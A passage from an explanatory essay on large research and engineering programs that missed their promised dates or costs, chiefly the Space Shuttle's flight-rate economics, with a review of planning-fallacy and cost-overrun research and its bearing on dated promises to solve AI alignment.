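# Large engineering research programs that overpromised and missed their goals, and what they imply for dated promises to solve AI alignment

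## What the programs promised and what they delivered

Governments pay for large research and engineering programs on the strength of a promise: a named result by a date, or at a price. Some of the most expensive programs of the past eighty years did not keep theirs. In March 1972 the US space agency NASA made the case for the Space Shuttle, a spacecraft that could return to Earth and fly again. NASA assumed 581 flights in the twelve years to 1990 and a saving of $5.2 billion over throwaway rockets. Those figures appear in GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress. Pielke (2011), in *Space Shuttle Costs*, counts fewer than 40 flights by the end of 1990. NASA flew 135 in all before it retired the fleet in 2011, according to The Planetary Society's *How Much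 Did it Cost to Create the Space Shuttle?*

Five other programs can be compared with the Shuttle. The United States began work on a nuclear-powered military airplane in 1946 and on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned shield against nuclear missiles, in 1983. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project set out to make machines that draw inferences from stored knowledge. In France, seven partners are building ITER, an experimental reactor that uses magnetic fields to hold hot fuel while its nuclei fuse. Unlike the others, the Human Genome Project, which read the sequence of human DNA, finished early and below its original cost estimate, though the promised medical advances were still to come.

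### What counts as a miss

Each of these programs came with two promises. The technical goal is what people promise to build or show, such as a flying aircraft or a sequenced genome. The payoff promise is the wider benefit they say will follow, such as cheap access to orbit or new treatments. People who disagree about whether a program worked are often judging it by different promises.

A program misses a goal when it passes the date or spends the budget its sponsors announced without achieving the technical goal or the payoff. If the sponsors gave no date, the miss becomes certain only when they give up or settle for something smaller. The standard has to be what they said when they asked for the money, because later plans usually already include the delay.

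Benefits that nobody promised do not change whether a program met its goals, but they do matter for whether it was worth the money. Borenstein (2011), in *Space shuttle's legacy*, credits the Shuttle with major scientific advances and with bringing Cold War enemies closer. Two former directors of SDI, Henry Cooper and James Abrahamson, listed the program's technical benefits in a 1993 article, which the National Institute for Public Policy first published and later reprinted in *From the Archive* (2023). The institute agrees with them that SDI prepared the way for today's missile defenses. Such claims tend to come from the people who ran the programs or from their supporters. They are also hard to test, because a fair test needs an estimate of what the same money would have bought elsewhere.

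### Four kinds of miss

The clearest failures are programs that never reached their technical goal. The US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission spent fifteen years trying to power an airplane with a nuclear reactor. When the government stopped the work in 1961, no airplane had flown on nuclear power and nobody had built a prototype, according to GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963). Engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat, but only on the ground. The program cost about $1.04 billion.

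SDI also ended without its shield, although the shield never had a deadline. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan asked scientists for the means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and warned that the task might not be finished by the end of the century. The program did work toward a presidential decision on deployment by the summer of 1993, but the administration later postponed it, according to GAO testimony to Congress (Conahan, *Strategic Defense Initiative Program*, 1991). In 1991 the first President Bush narrowed the mission from defending against a massive Soviet attack to defending against limited strikes. The government had spent $30.4 billion through fiscal 1993 (GAO, *Ballistic Missile Defense*, 1993), when the defense secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era".

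Other programs reach the technical goal late or over cost. ITER's engineers aim to get about 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. They once expected a first plasma, the hot ionised gas in which fusion happens, in 2016. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reported that the 2024 plan moved the start of operation to 2034. ITER belongs in this group only provisionally, because an outsider cannot easily tell a late success from a failure until a program finishes or its sponsors stop it.

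A program can also build what it promised and find that few people want it. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent ¥54.15 billion on the project between 1982 and 1992. The engineers built five models of a parallel inference machine, a computer that works through many logical deductions at once. The IPSJ Computer Museum, an online museum of Japanese computing, calls the system the world's fastest and largest computer for "knowledge information processing", which was a narrow category. In June 1992 the New York Times headlined its report "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". The most notable benefit in Watkins's summary is the training of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. A newspaper's judgement as the project closed is weak evidence about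 its long-run influence, but it does show that observers were not pointing to products.

The Shuttle is the clearest case of a program that reached its technical goal but not its promised payoff. NASA built a reusable orbiter, but it had promised 48 flights a year at a marginal cost of about $15 million each and got about four a year at an average of $1.5 billion, as Pielke told Michigan Public in *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011). That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a marginal cost covers only one extra flight while the average spreads the whole program over every flight, and because prices rose more than fourfold between 1971 and 2010. The promised $15 million is about $67 million in 2010 money. NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* gives an average cost of about $775 million to prepare and launch a mission in fiscal 2010, still more than eleven times the promise.

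The Human Genome Project finished early and under budget, but the medical advances it promised had no deadline, so they could not officially be late however slowly they came. Congress was told at the outset that the project would cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005. It finished in April 2003 for $2.7 billion, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), an announcement by NHGRI, the US institute that led the work. On the same day, NHGRI's director, Francis Collins, said that the promised medical advances could now speed up.

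### The six programs compared

| Program | Sponsor and years | Promise | Promised date or cost | Actual cost | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | US Air Force and Atomic Energy Commission, 1946–61 | Military airplane free of the range limits of chemical fuel | Engine ready for an aircraft by 1956 or 1957 | $1.04 billion | No nuclear flight, no prototype | GAO |
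| Space Shuttle | NASA, 1972–2011 | Cheap, frequent flights to orbit | 581 flights by 1990; $5.2 billion saved | Over $192 billion to 2010, in 2010 dollars | 135 flights in 30 years | GAO, Pielke, The Planetary Society |
| Fifth Generation Computer | MITI, Japan, 1982–92 | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | By the program's end | ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) | Five machine models; trained engineers | Ishikawa, IPSJ Computer Museum, Watkins |
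| Strategic Defense Initiative | US Department of Defense, 1983–93 | Nuclear missiles made obsolete | No date for the shield; deployment decision by summer 1993 | $30.4 billion | No shield; narrower mission from 1991 | Reagan, Conahan, GAO |
| ITER (magnetic fusion) | China, Europe, India, Japan, Korea, Russia, US; treaty 2006 | Ten times more fusion power than heating power | First plasma in 2016; €5 billion (2001 design) | Tens of billions of euros expected | Unfinished; operation planned for 2034 | Physics World |
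| Human Genome Project | US agencies with foreign partners, 1990–2003 | Human DNA sequence, then medical advances | End of 2005; $3 billion | $2.7 billion, in 1991 dollars | Sequence early; medical advances still ahead | NHGRI |

Each cost can be compared roughly with the promise in its row, but not with the other costs in the column. NASA puts the lifetime cost of the Shuttle program at $113.7 billion, far below Pielke's figure, because it did not adjust for inflation. The annual US genome budgets that Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists for 1988 to 2003 add up to about $3.8 billion, also unadjusted. Inflation explains part of the difference from the official $2.7 billion, and the rest presumably depends on which years and activities are counted. The SDI figure covers only development, and a deployed system would have cost far more.

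### Milestones, baselines and how they change

A milestone is an intermediate result, fixed in advance, for judging progress. A baseline is the official scope, schedule and cost for judging the whole program. Scope matters as much as schedule and cost, because managers can stay within a budget by planning to build less. In October 1988 the SDI Organization cut its estimate for the first phase of the shield from $145.7 billion to $69.1 billion. GAO (1989) found that the cut came partly from planning far fewer sensors and weapons, including about half as many space-based interceptors.

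Rebaselining means replacing a project's baseline plan with a new one and counting delay from the new plan. The size of ITER's delay depends heavily on which baseline is used. The 2016 plan scheduled the start of operation for 2025, and the date later moved to 2034, a slip of nine years. An earlier target was to start operation in 2016, which makes the slip eighteen years. Operation with the most important fuel, a mix of the hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium, has slipped only four years since the 2016 plan, from 2035 to 2039.

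Rebaselining does not in itself mean that a program has failed, but it becomes a problem when people lose track of the old baseline. A team needs a new schedule when everyone knows it can't meet the old one, and sometimes a program rebaselines because it is ahead. The genome planners replaced their first five-year plan in 1993, two years before it ran out, because they were making unexpected progress, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive*.

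Milestone inflation means presenting an easier, narrower or redefined result as the promised step. ITER's "first plasma", planned for 2025, came close to this. It would have been a brief machine test before workers installed the heat-exhaust system and further shielding, with full plasma current following only in 2032. Pietro Barabaschi, who became ITER's director-general in 2022, called the 2025 plasma "rather symbolic". He had a motive for playing down a target he was about to abandon, but the schedule supports his description.

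The genome scientists described their partial result more carefully. They called the June 2000 sequence, which had about 150,000 gaps, a working draft. A finished sequence had to have fewer than one error per 10,000 letters, with gaps only where the technology of the time could not read the DNA reliably. The finished version still had nearly 400 gaps, but anyone could check it against that standard.

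### Why research is harder to date than construction

A builder can predict with some confidence when a bridge will be finished, because engineers have built bridges before and the estimate depends mostly on labour and materials. A completion date for research is also a guess about discoveries, since nobody knows beforehand whether a solution exists. Adding staff will usually shorten the labour, but it may not make the discoveries come any sooner.

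If a plan needs five discoveries, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A manager whose five team leaders each say "probably" can therefore still announce a date that will be missed two times in three. A second, independent route to each discovery, also with an 80 percent chance, would raise the chance for each discovery to 96 percent and for the whole plan to about 82 percent. That is one reason to fund rival designs, as the nuclear aircraft's sponsors did with two engine schemes. However, rival designs are seldom fully independent; two reactor designs, for example, may both need the same heat-resistant material.

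The nuclear aircraft program went from an estimate that success was probable to a target date in just over two years. In September 1948, reviewers working through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that some version of nuclear flight was a strong probability given enough money and competent people, though nobody could guarantee success. According to GAO, a Pentagon board recommended in December 1950 that an engine be developed for installation in an aircraft by 1956 or 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission later said that the program had started at the upper limits of nuclear technology and had needed many breakthroughs.

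Most large programs mix research with construction, and the more research they need, the less their promised dates can be trusted. Biologists could already read DNA when the genome project began. Yet Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that recommended the project, recalled that in 1988 its members were not sure an accuracy of 99.9 percent was possible. SDI's technology was much less developed. Conahan warned Congress that cost estimates are less reliable when nobody has experience making the technology, and he wanted critical decisions to depend on test results instead of scheduled dates.

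### From the forecast to the decision to stop

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Companies and researchers set deadlines for it because they expect such systems within years and want a working method first. In 2023, for example, OpenAI gave itself four years to find one.

Any dated promise about research starts with a forecast, often made by someone who wants the work to go ahead. Psychologists have found that people expect their own tasks to go better than similar tasks went before, a tendency they call the planning fallacy. Sponsors then need to justify the program. The justification for the Shuttle was largely a saving that depended on an assumed number of flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the 2003 loss of an orbiter, traced the vehicle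 to a series of political compromises. A political leader may also set the goal before engineers know how to reach it, as Reagan did with SDI.

A program's objectives can change after it is funded. The nuclear aircraft program alternated between research and urgent weapon development, and GAO doubted that such complex work could reach its goal efficiently without some stability. A program can also meet its milestones while missing its larger goal, as the Fifth Generation project did. Completion dates can slip, sometimes several times, as ITER's have. President Kennedy canceled the nuclear aircraft in 1961, after fifteen years of work. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported that he judged a militarily useful airplane "still very remote" and expected the first experimental flight alone to cost at least another billion dollars.

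## Why forecasts for large projects come out too optimistic

Large projects finish late or over budget far more often than they finish early or under budget. Researchers have three main explanations. Forecasters may sincerely trust their own plans too much, or they may deliberately lower their estimates to win approval. Sponsors may also tend to pick the proposals whose estimates happen to be too low. All three can happen in the same project, and an overrun alone is not enough to tell which did.

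### Predicting from the plan

Kahneman and Tversky argued in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) that overoptimistic schedules arise because people rely mainly on the details of the case, even when those details are scanty, and give too little weight to the record of similar cases. Someone predicting the sales of a new novel, for example, may focus on its author and plot and neglect how similar novels have sold. Psychologists now call forecasting from the details the inside view and forecasting from the record the outside view.

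A forecaster who takes the inside view works through the steps of the plan and imagines each one going roughly as intended. A building, for example, will be ready on time only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but with enough of them at least one will probably occur. A plan that needs five discoveries will probably be late for the same reason, even if each discovery is likely. Forecasters often add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky thought it was rarely enough, because people stay too close to their first figure. A forecaster who starts from the record of past buildings doesn't have to guess which problem will occur, because that record already includes delays from strikes and storms.

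Kahneman and Tversky named scientists among the people most prone to this planning fallacy, even after long experience of missing their own schedules. They also noted that some research questions have hardly any past cases to consult, such as when someone will find an effective cure for leukemia, so an expert has only the inside view. But they thought percentage overruns might be comparable across quite different technologies, which is the idea behind forecasting from past projects.

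Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the error in people who had nothing to gain from an optimistic forecast. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing honors theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and asked each to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit. They also asked for the dates if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis arrived.

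On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 30 percent finished by the date they had called most accurate. The average worst-case forecast was 48.6 days, and just over half of the students took longer than their own worst case. The gap between the average worst case and the average result was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance. But the results leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so they understate the delays. Although the forecasts were too early, they were informative, because students who predicted a longer wait usually took longer (the correlation was 0.77).

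In further experiments, Buehler and his colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting. Most talked about their plans and said little about how earlier tasks had gone. When they explained past delays, they tended to blame outside events that seemed unlikely to happen again. The bias disappeared when the experimenters told people to connect their past experience with the new prediction. People who predicted when someone else would finish expected that person to take longer than they did.

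*Backward planning* reviews later studies by other researchers, who found the same tendency in personal, academic and work tasks. Professionals make the error too. Kahneman and Tversky cited a 1970 study in which engineers underestimated how long power-station repairs would take. Working in a team may make the error worse. The British Psychological Society describes a 2005 study in which people who made their estimates together focused on their own skills and their teammates' apparent ability, and became more optimistic.

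### What the project records count

The best-known figures for large projects come from the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final construction costs of 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects with their budgets when the decision to build was made. After adjustment for inflation, 86 percent of the projects had cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28 percent. Rail projects ran over by 45 percent on average and roads by 20 percent. Estimates had not become more accurate in seventy years. The sample was not random, since it included every project with reliable records. The researchers suspected that badly run projects were less likely to have such records, which would make the true average overrun higher.

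Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner later gave broader figures in their book *How Big Things Get Done*. In their summary for Next Big Idea Club, nearly 48 percent of big projects finished on budget, 8.5 percent finished on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent did both and delivered the expected benefits. Gardner told Mind Tools (2023) that the database held more than 16,000 projects. If the percentages describe the same set of projects, more than four in five of the projects that finished on budget were late, which suggests that deadlines are harder to meet than budgets.

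The newest figures, which cover only cost, come from *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026). It compares 11,011 projects of 23 types, again adjusting for inflation and starting from the budget at the final investment decision. About 51 percent ran over budget. That is well below the 86 percent reported in 2002, perhaps partly because the mix of projects is different, with nearly half of the newer ones in information technology. The overruns varied widely by project type.

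| Project type | Number of projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Defense | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

Fewer than one in five of the technology projects overran by more than half, so a minority with very large overruns must have raised that average a lot. A forecaster could be about right for the typical project and still badly wrong about the average.

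None of the 23 project types is research. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors argue that solar farms stay on budget because builders repeat one standard part, the solar cell, many times, while one-of-a-kind projects go wrong. If they are right, a research program should overrun its budget more like an aerospace project than a solar farm, and probably by more, since aerospace projects often build on proven designs. That is a guess from neighboring fields, and fusion planners rely on the same kind of evidence. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how they now correct their early estimates with overrun statistics from other large projects. It acknowledges that the pattern may not carry over to fusion, but says this is the only practical way to base the correction on evidence.

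### Optimism or deception

In 1987 Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, told investors that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. The allowance was far too small, but that alone doesn't show whether the directors believed in it.

In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that strategic misrepresentation, which they also called lying, best explained the transport overruns. They argued that honest errors would fall more evenly on both sides of the true cost, and that honest forecasters would have improved over seventy years. Forecasters who learn that low estimates win approval have no reason to improve.

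Martin Wachs, who studied transit planning in the United States, interviewed officials, consultants and planners, and many told him that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts to please a local elected official. People seldom admit to this, so the interviews are good evidence that it happens. But Wachs studied only a few cases and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common it is.

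The argument about learning is weaker. Students in a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected, and the thesis writers were still too optimistic. Kahneman and Tversky compared such errors to optical illusions, which remain convincing to people who know about them. A whole profession could therefore stay sincerely optimistic for decades. Flyvbjerg later gave sincere error more weight. He and his coauthors had rejected optimism as a primary cause in 2002, but *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) named behavioral bias as the root cause, including both deliberate and unintended underestimation.

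The most direct way to tell sincere optimism from deception is to compare forecasters' public statements with their private documents. A sincere optimist gives the same date in both, while someone misleading a sponsor is likely to have a later date in a memo or working schedule. Researchers rarely see such documents for more than a few projects.

A less direct test of whether forecasters shade their numbers to win money is whether the bias is larger where projects compete for it. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors noted in 2002 that American states receive most highway money by formula, while large rail projects more often have to win a vote, and that cost overruns on roads were less than half as large as those on rail. They offered the difference in funding only as a speculative explanation, and rail projects may simply be harder to estimate. A larger bias where more is at stake would not prove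 lying either, because people also find it easier to believe what they want to be true. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people frequently underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it, which is more telling because it is hard to explain as strategy.

### How honest estimates still disappoint

Projects can overrun even when every forecaster is honest and the estimates are right on average. A sponsor who picks the project with the lowest estimate will often pick one whose forecaster underestimated the cost. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

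Suppose several teams propose equally useful projects, each of which will cost $100 million. Each team's estimate is equally likely to be $80 million, $100 million or $120 million, independently of the others. The sponsor funds the project with the lowest estimate.

| Proposals to choose from | Average winning estimate | Chance of an overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 33% |
| 3 | $86.7 million | 70% |
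| 10 | $80.3 million | 98% |

With three proposals, the sponsor avoids an overrun only if no team estimates $80 million, and the chance of that is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. With ten proposals, an overrun is almost certain, even though nobody has lied and no team tends to guess low. Similarly, a sponsor who backs the team promising the earliest result will probably back one that has underestimated the work.

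Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, proved that this kind of bias must arise whenever uncertain forecasts influence which projects go ahead. To see how large it might be, they took 461 road and rail proposals from Sweden and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They added random errors and selected the 100 projects that seemed to offer the most benefit for their cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the selected projects cost about 15 percent more than forecast. With a standard deviation of 50 percent, the overrun was about 30 percent, close to what Flyvbjerg's team had found in real projects.

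Stricter selection makes the disappointment worse, because a project then needs a more favorable estimate to be chosen. Strict selection is still better than choosing at random, since the selected projects are better on average than the rejected ones. The disappointment is smaller when the best proposals are much better than the rest, so the example above, in which all the projects are equally good, exaggerates it.

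Eliasson and Fosgerau's proof removes one of the main arguments that forecasters lie, which is that honest errors would balance out. They acknowledge that it does not show that forecasters are honest. Selection also cannot explain the late theses, because nobody chose those students for the dates they promised. It can affect a program without rivals, though, because, as Eliasson and Fosgerau point out, a large project has usually passed earlier rounds of screening before the public hears of it.

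### The dispute over baselines and scope

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate researchers start from. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the 2002 study and called "error or lie" a false choice. They thought that measuring from the estimate at the decision to build inflates overruns, and preferred to measure from the budget at the signing of contracts. They also put more weight on complexity and on changes in what the builders are asked to build. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, reports their main counterexample, a set of 836 Australian transport projects of which 66 percent came in on or under budget.

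Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the contract budget is the right starting point for judging contractors. But legislators approve a project based on the earlier estimate, so that is the figure to use when judging whether they were well informed. The Australian figures were also seriously flawed, because early cost data were missing for 68 percent of the projects and the analysts assumed that none of these had run over in the early stages. Among 51 projects for which the same analysts collected the data by hand, 65 percent ran over, and the average overrun was 52 percent.

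The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured against. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson 2024) followed Swedish road and rail projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Estimated costs rose by almost 60 percent on average before construction was ready to start. For projects finished between 2004 and 2022, however, final costs were only 4 percent above the estimate at the government's go-ahead. Officially, the government decides at the go-ahead, but it very rarely drops a project once it is in the plan. In practice it commits on the basis of the early estimate, which supports Flyvbjerg's choice of an early baseline.

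Most of the Swedish increase came from a minority of projects. Costs rose by 20 percent or less for half of the projects, and the most common change was close to zero. Eliasson suggests that planners estimated each project's most likely cost, which is lower than the average cost when a few projects go badly wrong. That would be another way for honest forecasts to come out low. He also sees little reason for Sweden's transport agency to lie, because its budget does not depend on individual project estimates, but outside groups that want a particular road or railway do have a motive.

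Flyvbjerg argues that planners should expect a project's scope to change. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), he says that biased planners underestimate the scope, which then grows during the work and raises the cost. This is convincing as an argument about forecasting, because planners can learn from past projects that some changes will come, even if they cannot know which. It is less convincing as an explanation of why costs rise. Planners of the Los Angeles Blue Line, a light rail route, added safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences at substantial cost, and some of that money bought a better railway than the one in the original budget. Flyvbjerg's team suspects that promoters leave such items out at first to keep the price low, but confirming this would require checking each project.

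The two sides continued to disagree. In *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) dismissed the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport as a product of flawed methods. Flyvbjerg's team replied that Love and colleagues had ignored nearly all the statistical errors it had pointed out.

### Whether ignorance helps good projects start

The economist Hirschman defended overoptimism in *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967). He argued that planners underestimate the difficulties ahead but also underestimate their own ability to solve them, because creativity comes as a surprise and nobody can count on it in advance. If planners had known about the difficulties, they might never have started some valuable projects. Hirschman had studied eleven large projects, which is enough to show that this can happen but not how often.

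Flyvbjerg tested the idea on a much larger set of projects in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* and rejected it. If Hirschman had described the typical project, benefits would have exceeded their forecasts by more than costs exceeded theirs. Instead, Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) that average benefits fell short of forecasts in every type of project. They measured benefits by use, such as the traffic on a road or the output of a power plant, and acknowledged the objection that Hirschman's gains might appear only after the first year. Benefits that nobody had planned for would also be easy to miss.

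Lavagnon Ika, a critic of Flyvbjerg, reached a more favorable result with 161 projects. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) objected in *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era* that Ika had relied on project supervisors' recollections. The supervisors rated their projects on a seven-point scale, and Ika counted four of the seven points as success, so even random answers would have made most projects look successful. This description comes from Ika's opponents, but if it is accurate, the ratings are weak evidence that the projects succeeded. Flyvbjerg accepts in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018) that benefits sometimes outgrow costs, as Hirschman described, and denies only that this is typical.

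Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's argument on infrastructure such as roads and power plants. The argument is more plausible for research, where most of the work is solving unforeseen problems. Even in research, it is a reason to start a project but doesn't give a sponsor any reason to believe the promised date.

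## Savings that depended on an assumed flight rate: the Space Shuttle

A sponsor's conditions for approval can shape a forecast, as the case for the Space Shuttle shows. In 1969 NASA wanted a large program to follow the Apollo Moon landings, but the Nixon administration was cutting its budget. NASA proposed a reusable spacecraft. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed agencies' spending plans for the president, asked whether it would cost less than continuing to use disposable rockets.

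The Shuttle would cost billions to develop in the 1970s and save money only in the 1980s, so the economic case for it depended on how much later savings were worth. The bureau wanted a return of 10 percent a year after inflation. At that rate, a dollar saved in 1980 justifies spending only 42 cents in 1971. Heppenheimer's *The Space Shuttle Decision* (1999), a history that NASA published, gives the bureau's first results. The return was 1.5 percent at an average of 28 flights a year, 5 percent at 40 and 9 percent at 55, so NASA could get closer to the target by forecasting more flights.

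Cheaper launches alone could not save much, because NASA was spending less than 4 percent of its budget on throwaway rockets. Robert Lindley, who ran NASA's economic studies, therefore counted savings on the satellites too. Engineers spent heavily to make satellites light and extremely reliable, because nobody could reach them after launch. Lindley reasoned that if astronauts could repair satellites or bring them home, manufacturers could build them from heavier standard parts for less money. Joseph McGolrick, a NASA manager, recalled in 1984 that Lindley had charmed colleagues into estimating these savings after they objected that nobody could know them yet.

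On the bureau's recommendation, NASA hired Mathematica, the economist Oskar Morgenstern's firm. The Aerospace Corporation, a contractor with close ties to the Air Force, supplied the flight numbers. It collected lists of what NASA, the Air Force and a commercial satellite company hoped to launch, which added up to 736 Shuttle flights between 1978 and 1990, or about 57 a year. Even at that rate, developing, building and flying the Shuttle would cost $18.3 billion, compared with $14.7 billion for existing rockets. The Shuttle came out $14 billion ahead only after the analysts added the expected savings on satellites. Mathematica calculated that it would break even at 506 flights, or 39 a year.

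Economists at the budget office, which became the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 1970, did not believe the forecast. One of them, William Niskanen, said NASA's flight numbers "start at a number that strains credibility and go up from there". Mathematica pointed out that American launches in the late 1960s had been equivalent to about 51 Shuttle flights a year. But NASA had a much larger budget then, and the Air Force was about to replace its small spy satellites with larger ones launched far less often. Satellite owners also told NASA they did not want their old satellites back. Shaver, Dreyfuss and colleagues (1970), working at RAND for the Air Force, had already concluded in *The Space Shuttle as an Element in the National Space Program* that the immediate economic case for the Shuttle depended on the pace of the whole space program.

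### A cheaper design and a longer list of flights

In May 1971 OMB proposed to cap NASA's spending at $3.2 billion a year. According to Heppenheimer, NASA responded by limiting the Shuttle to $1 billion a year, less than half of the original design's peak annual cost. Engineers gave up the piloted, reusable booster and moved the orbiter's fuel into an external tank that would be discarded on every flight. These changes would reduce the cost of development but increase the cost of each flight.

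*Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972) reworked the case for this design. It put the one-time costs at $7.5 billion, down from $12.8 billion, and found that the Shuttle would pay for itself if the country flew it 25 to 30 times a year. It also tested smaller programs than before, of 514 and 624 flights over twelve years. The conclusion depended on the flight rate, but Congress had not reviewed the missions in detail, let alone agreed to fund them.

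In March 1972 NASA published its forecast of 581 flights and a saving of $5.2 billion. Thirteen months later, while GAO was checking those figures, NASA replaced them with 779 flights and a saving of $16 billion. Almost none of the new saving would come from cheaper launches. NASA expected to save $19.9 billion on satellites and other payloads and $0.3 billion on transport, less $4.2 billion in extra development and other costs. GAO also applied the 10 percent discount rate to the 1972 plan and found no saving by 1990, with costs of $14.4 billion for the Shuttle and $14.2 billion for existing rockets.

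NASA told GAO that economics had never been the main reason for building the Shuttle. If so, its officials had estimated the savings largely because OMB asked them to. Calling this strategic misrepresentation would require evidence that they privately expected far fewer flights than the estimates assumed.

### How the flight rate sets the cost of a flight

NASA had to pay engineers and launch crews and maintain its launch pads whether or not an orbiter left the ground. The average cost of a flight therefore has two parts:

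average cost per flight = fixed annual cost / flights per year + marginal cost per flight

The marginal cost of each flight includes fuel and a new external tank. Suppose it is $45 million and the fixed cost is $3 billion a year.

| Flights per year | Share of fixed cost | Marginal cost | Average cost per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $50 million | $45 million | $95 million |
| 24 | $125 million | $45 million | $170 million |
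| 5 | $600 million | $45 million | $645 million |

A flight costs almost seven times as much at five flights a year as at sixty, although the vehicle and the fixed cost are the same. The figure for sixty is probably too low, because a fleet flying every week would need more orbiters and staff, which would raise the fixed cost.

These round numbers are close to the real ones. GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993) reports that NASA put the marginal cost at $44.4 million and the average at $413.5 million for fiscal 1993. The formula gives $420 million at eight flights a year, and NASA flew the Shuttle eight times in 1992 and seven times in 1993. Yearly figures compiled by Pielke show that spending depended little on the number of flights. In 2010 dollars, NASA spent $5.6 billion on the Shuttle in 1985, when it flew a record nine times, and $5.5 billion in 1988, when it flew twice.

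Officials could make a Shuttle flight look cheap or expensive by choosing which cost to report. When GAO examined the cost of the space station, NASA wanted to count each flight at its marginal cost of $84 million, but GAO's *Space Station* used the average, $435 million. The marginal cost is right for deciding whether to add one flight to a schedule, but it is misleading for a project that needs many flights, because such a project is a large part of the reason for keeping the fleet.

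### The promise and the record

In 1972 NASA advertised that a fully loaded Shuttle would carry cargo to orbit for $160 a pound. For a 65,000-pound load, that is $10.4 million a flight in 1971 dollars, or about $46 million in 2010 dollars. Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated that the actual average cost per flight was about $1.5 billion in 2010 dollars, some 33 times as much.

This comparison, like the one with the promised $15 million, exaggerates the gap, because only the $1.5 billion includes development and the orbiters. The $160 a pound was also misleading, because it assumed a full Shuttle, while NASA expected the average load to fill only about 12 percent of the capacity. GAO calculated the cost using all the launch costs and the planned loads, and got $3,500 a pound, more than the $3,100 for existing rockets.

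A fairer test compares NASA's total planned launch costs through 1990 with what it spent. The planned cost below is GAO's total of $16.1 billion, converted from 1971 dollars, and the actual cost is the sum of Pielke's yearly figures. The two may not cover exactly the same items.

| Through 1990, in 2010 dollars | Plan of March 1972 | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Development, orbiters and launches | $71 billion | $98 billion |
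| Flights | 581 | 38 |
| Average cost per flight | $123 million | $2.6 billion |

NASA spent about 38 percent more than planned, below the 60 percent average overrun in Flyvbjerg's aerospace projects, but it flew the Shuttle only about one fifteenth as often as planned. The marginal cost of a flight was fairly close to the promise. NASA reported $44.4 million for 1993, or about $63 million in 2010 dollars, compared with the $46 million implied in 1972, although it may have defined the two figures differently.

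GAO (1982) found that the projected average cost of a Shuttle launch rose 73 percent between 1976 and 1980, after adjusting for inflation and before the first launch. NASA had based its prices for outside customers on the 1976 estimate, and GAO expected it to lose $1.2 billion on flights for those customers through 1985.

In 1992, Pielke and Byerly used eight years of experience with the shuttle to predict an average cost of about $800 million a flight for 1991 to 2010. The actual average was about $1 billion. Their prediction was too low, even though they overestimated yearly spending by almost a third, because they expected eight flights a year and NASA averaged 4.7.

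### Why the orbiters could not fly every week

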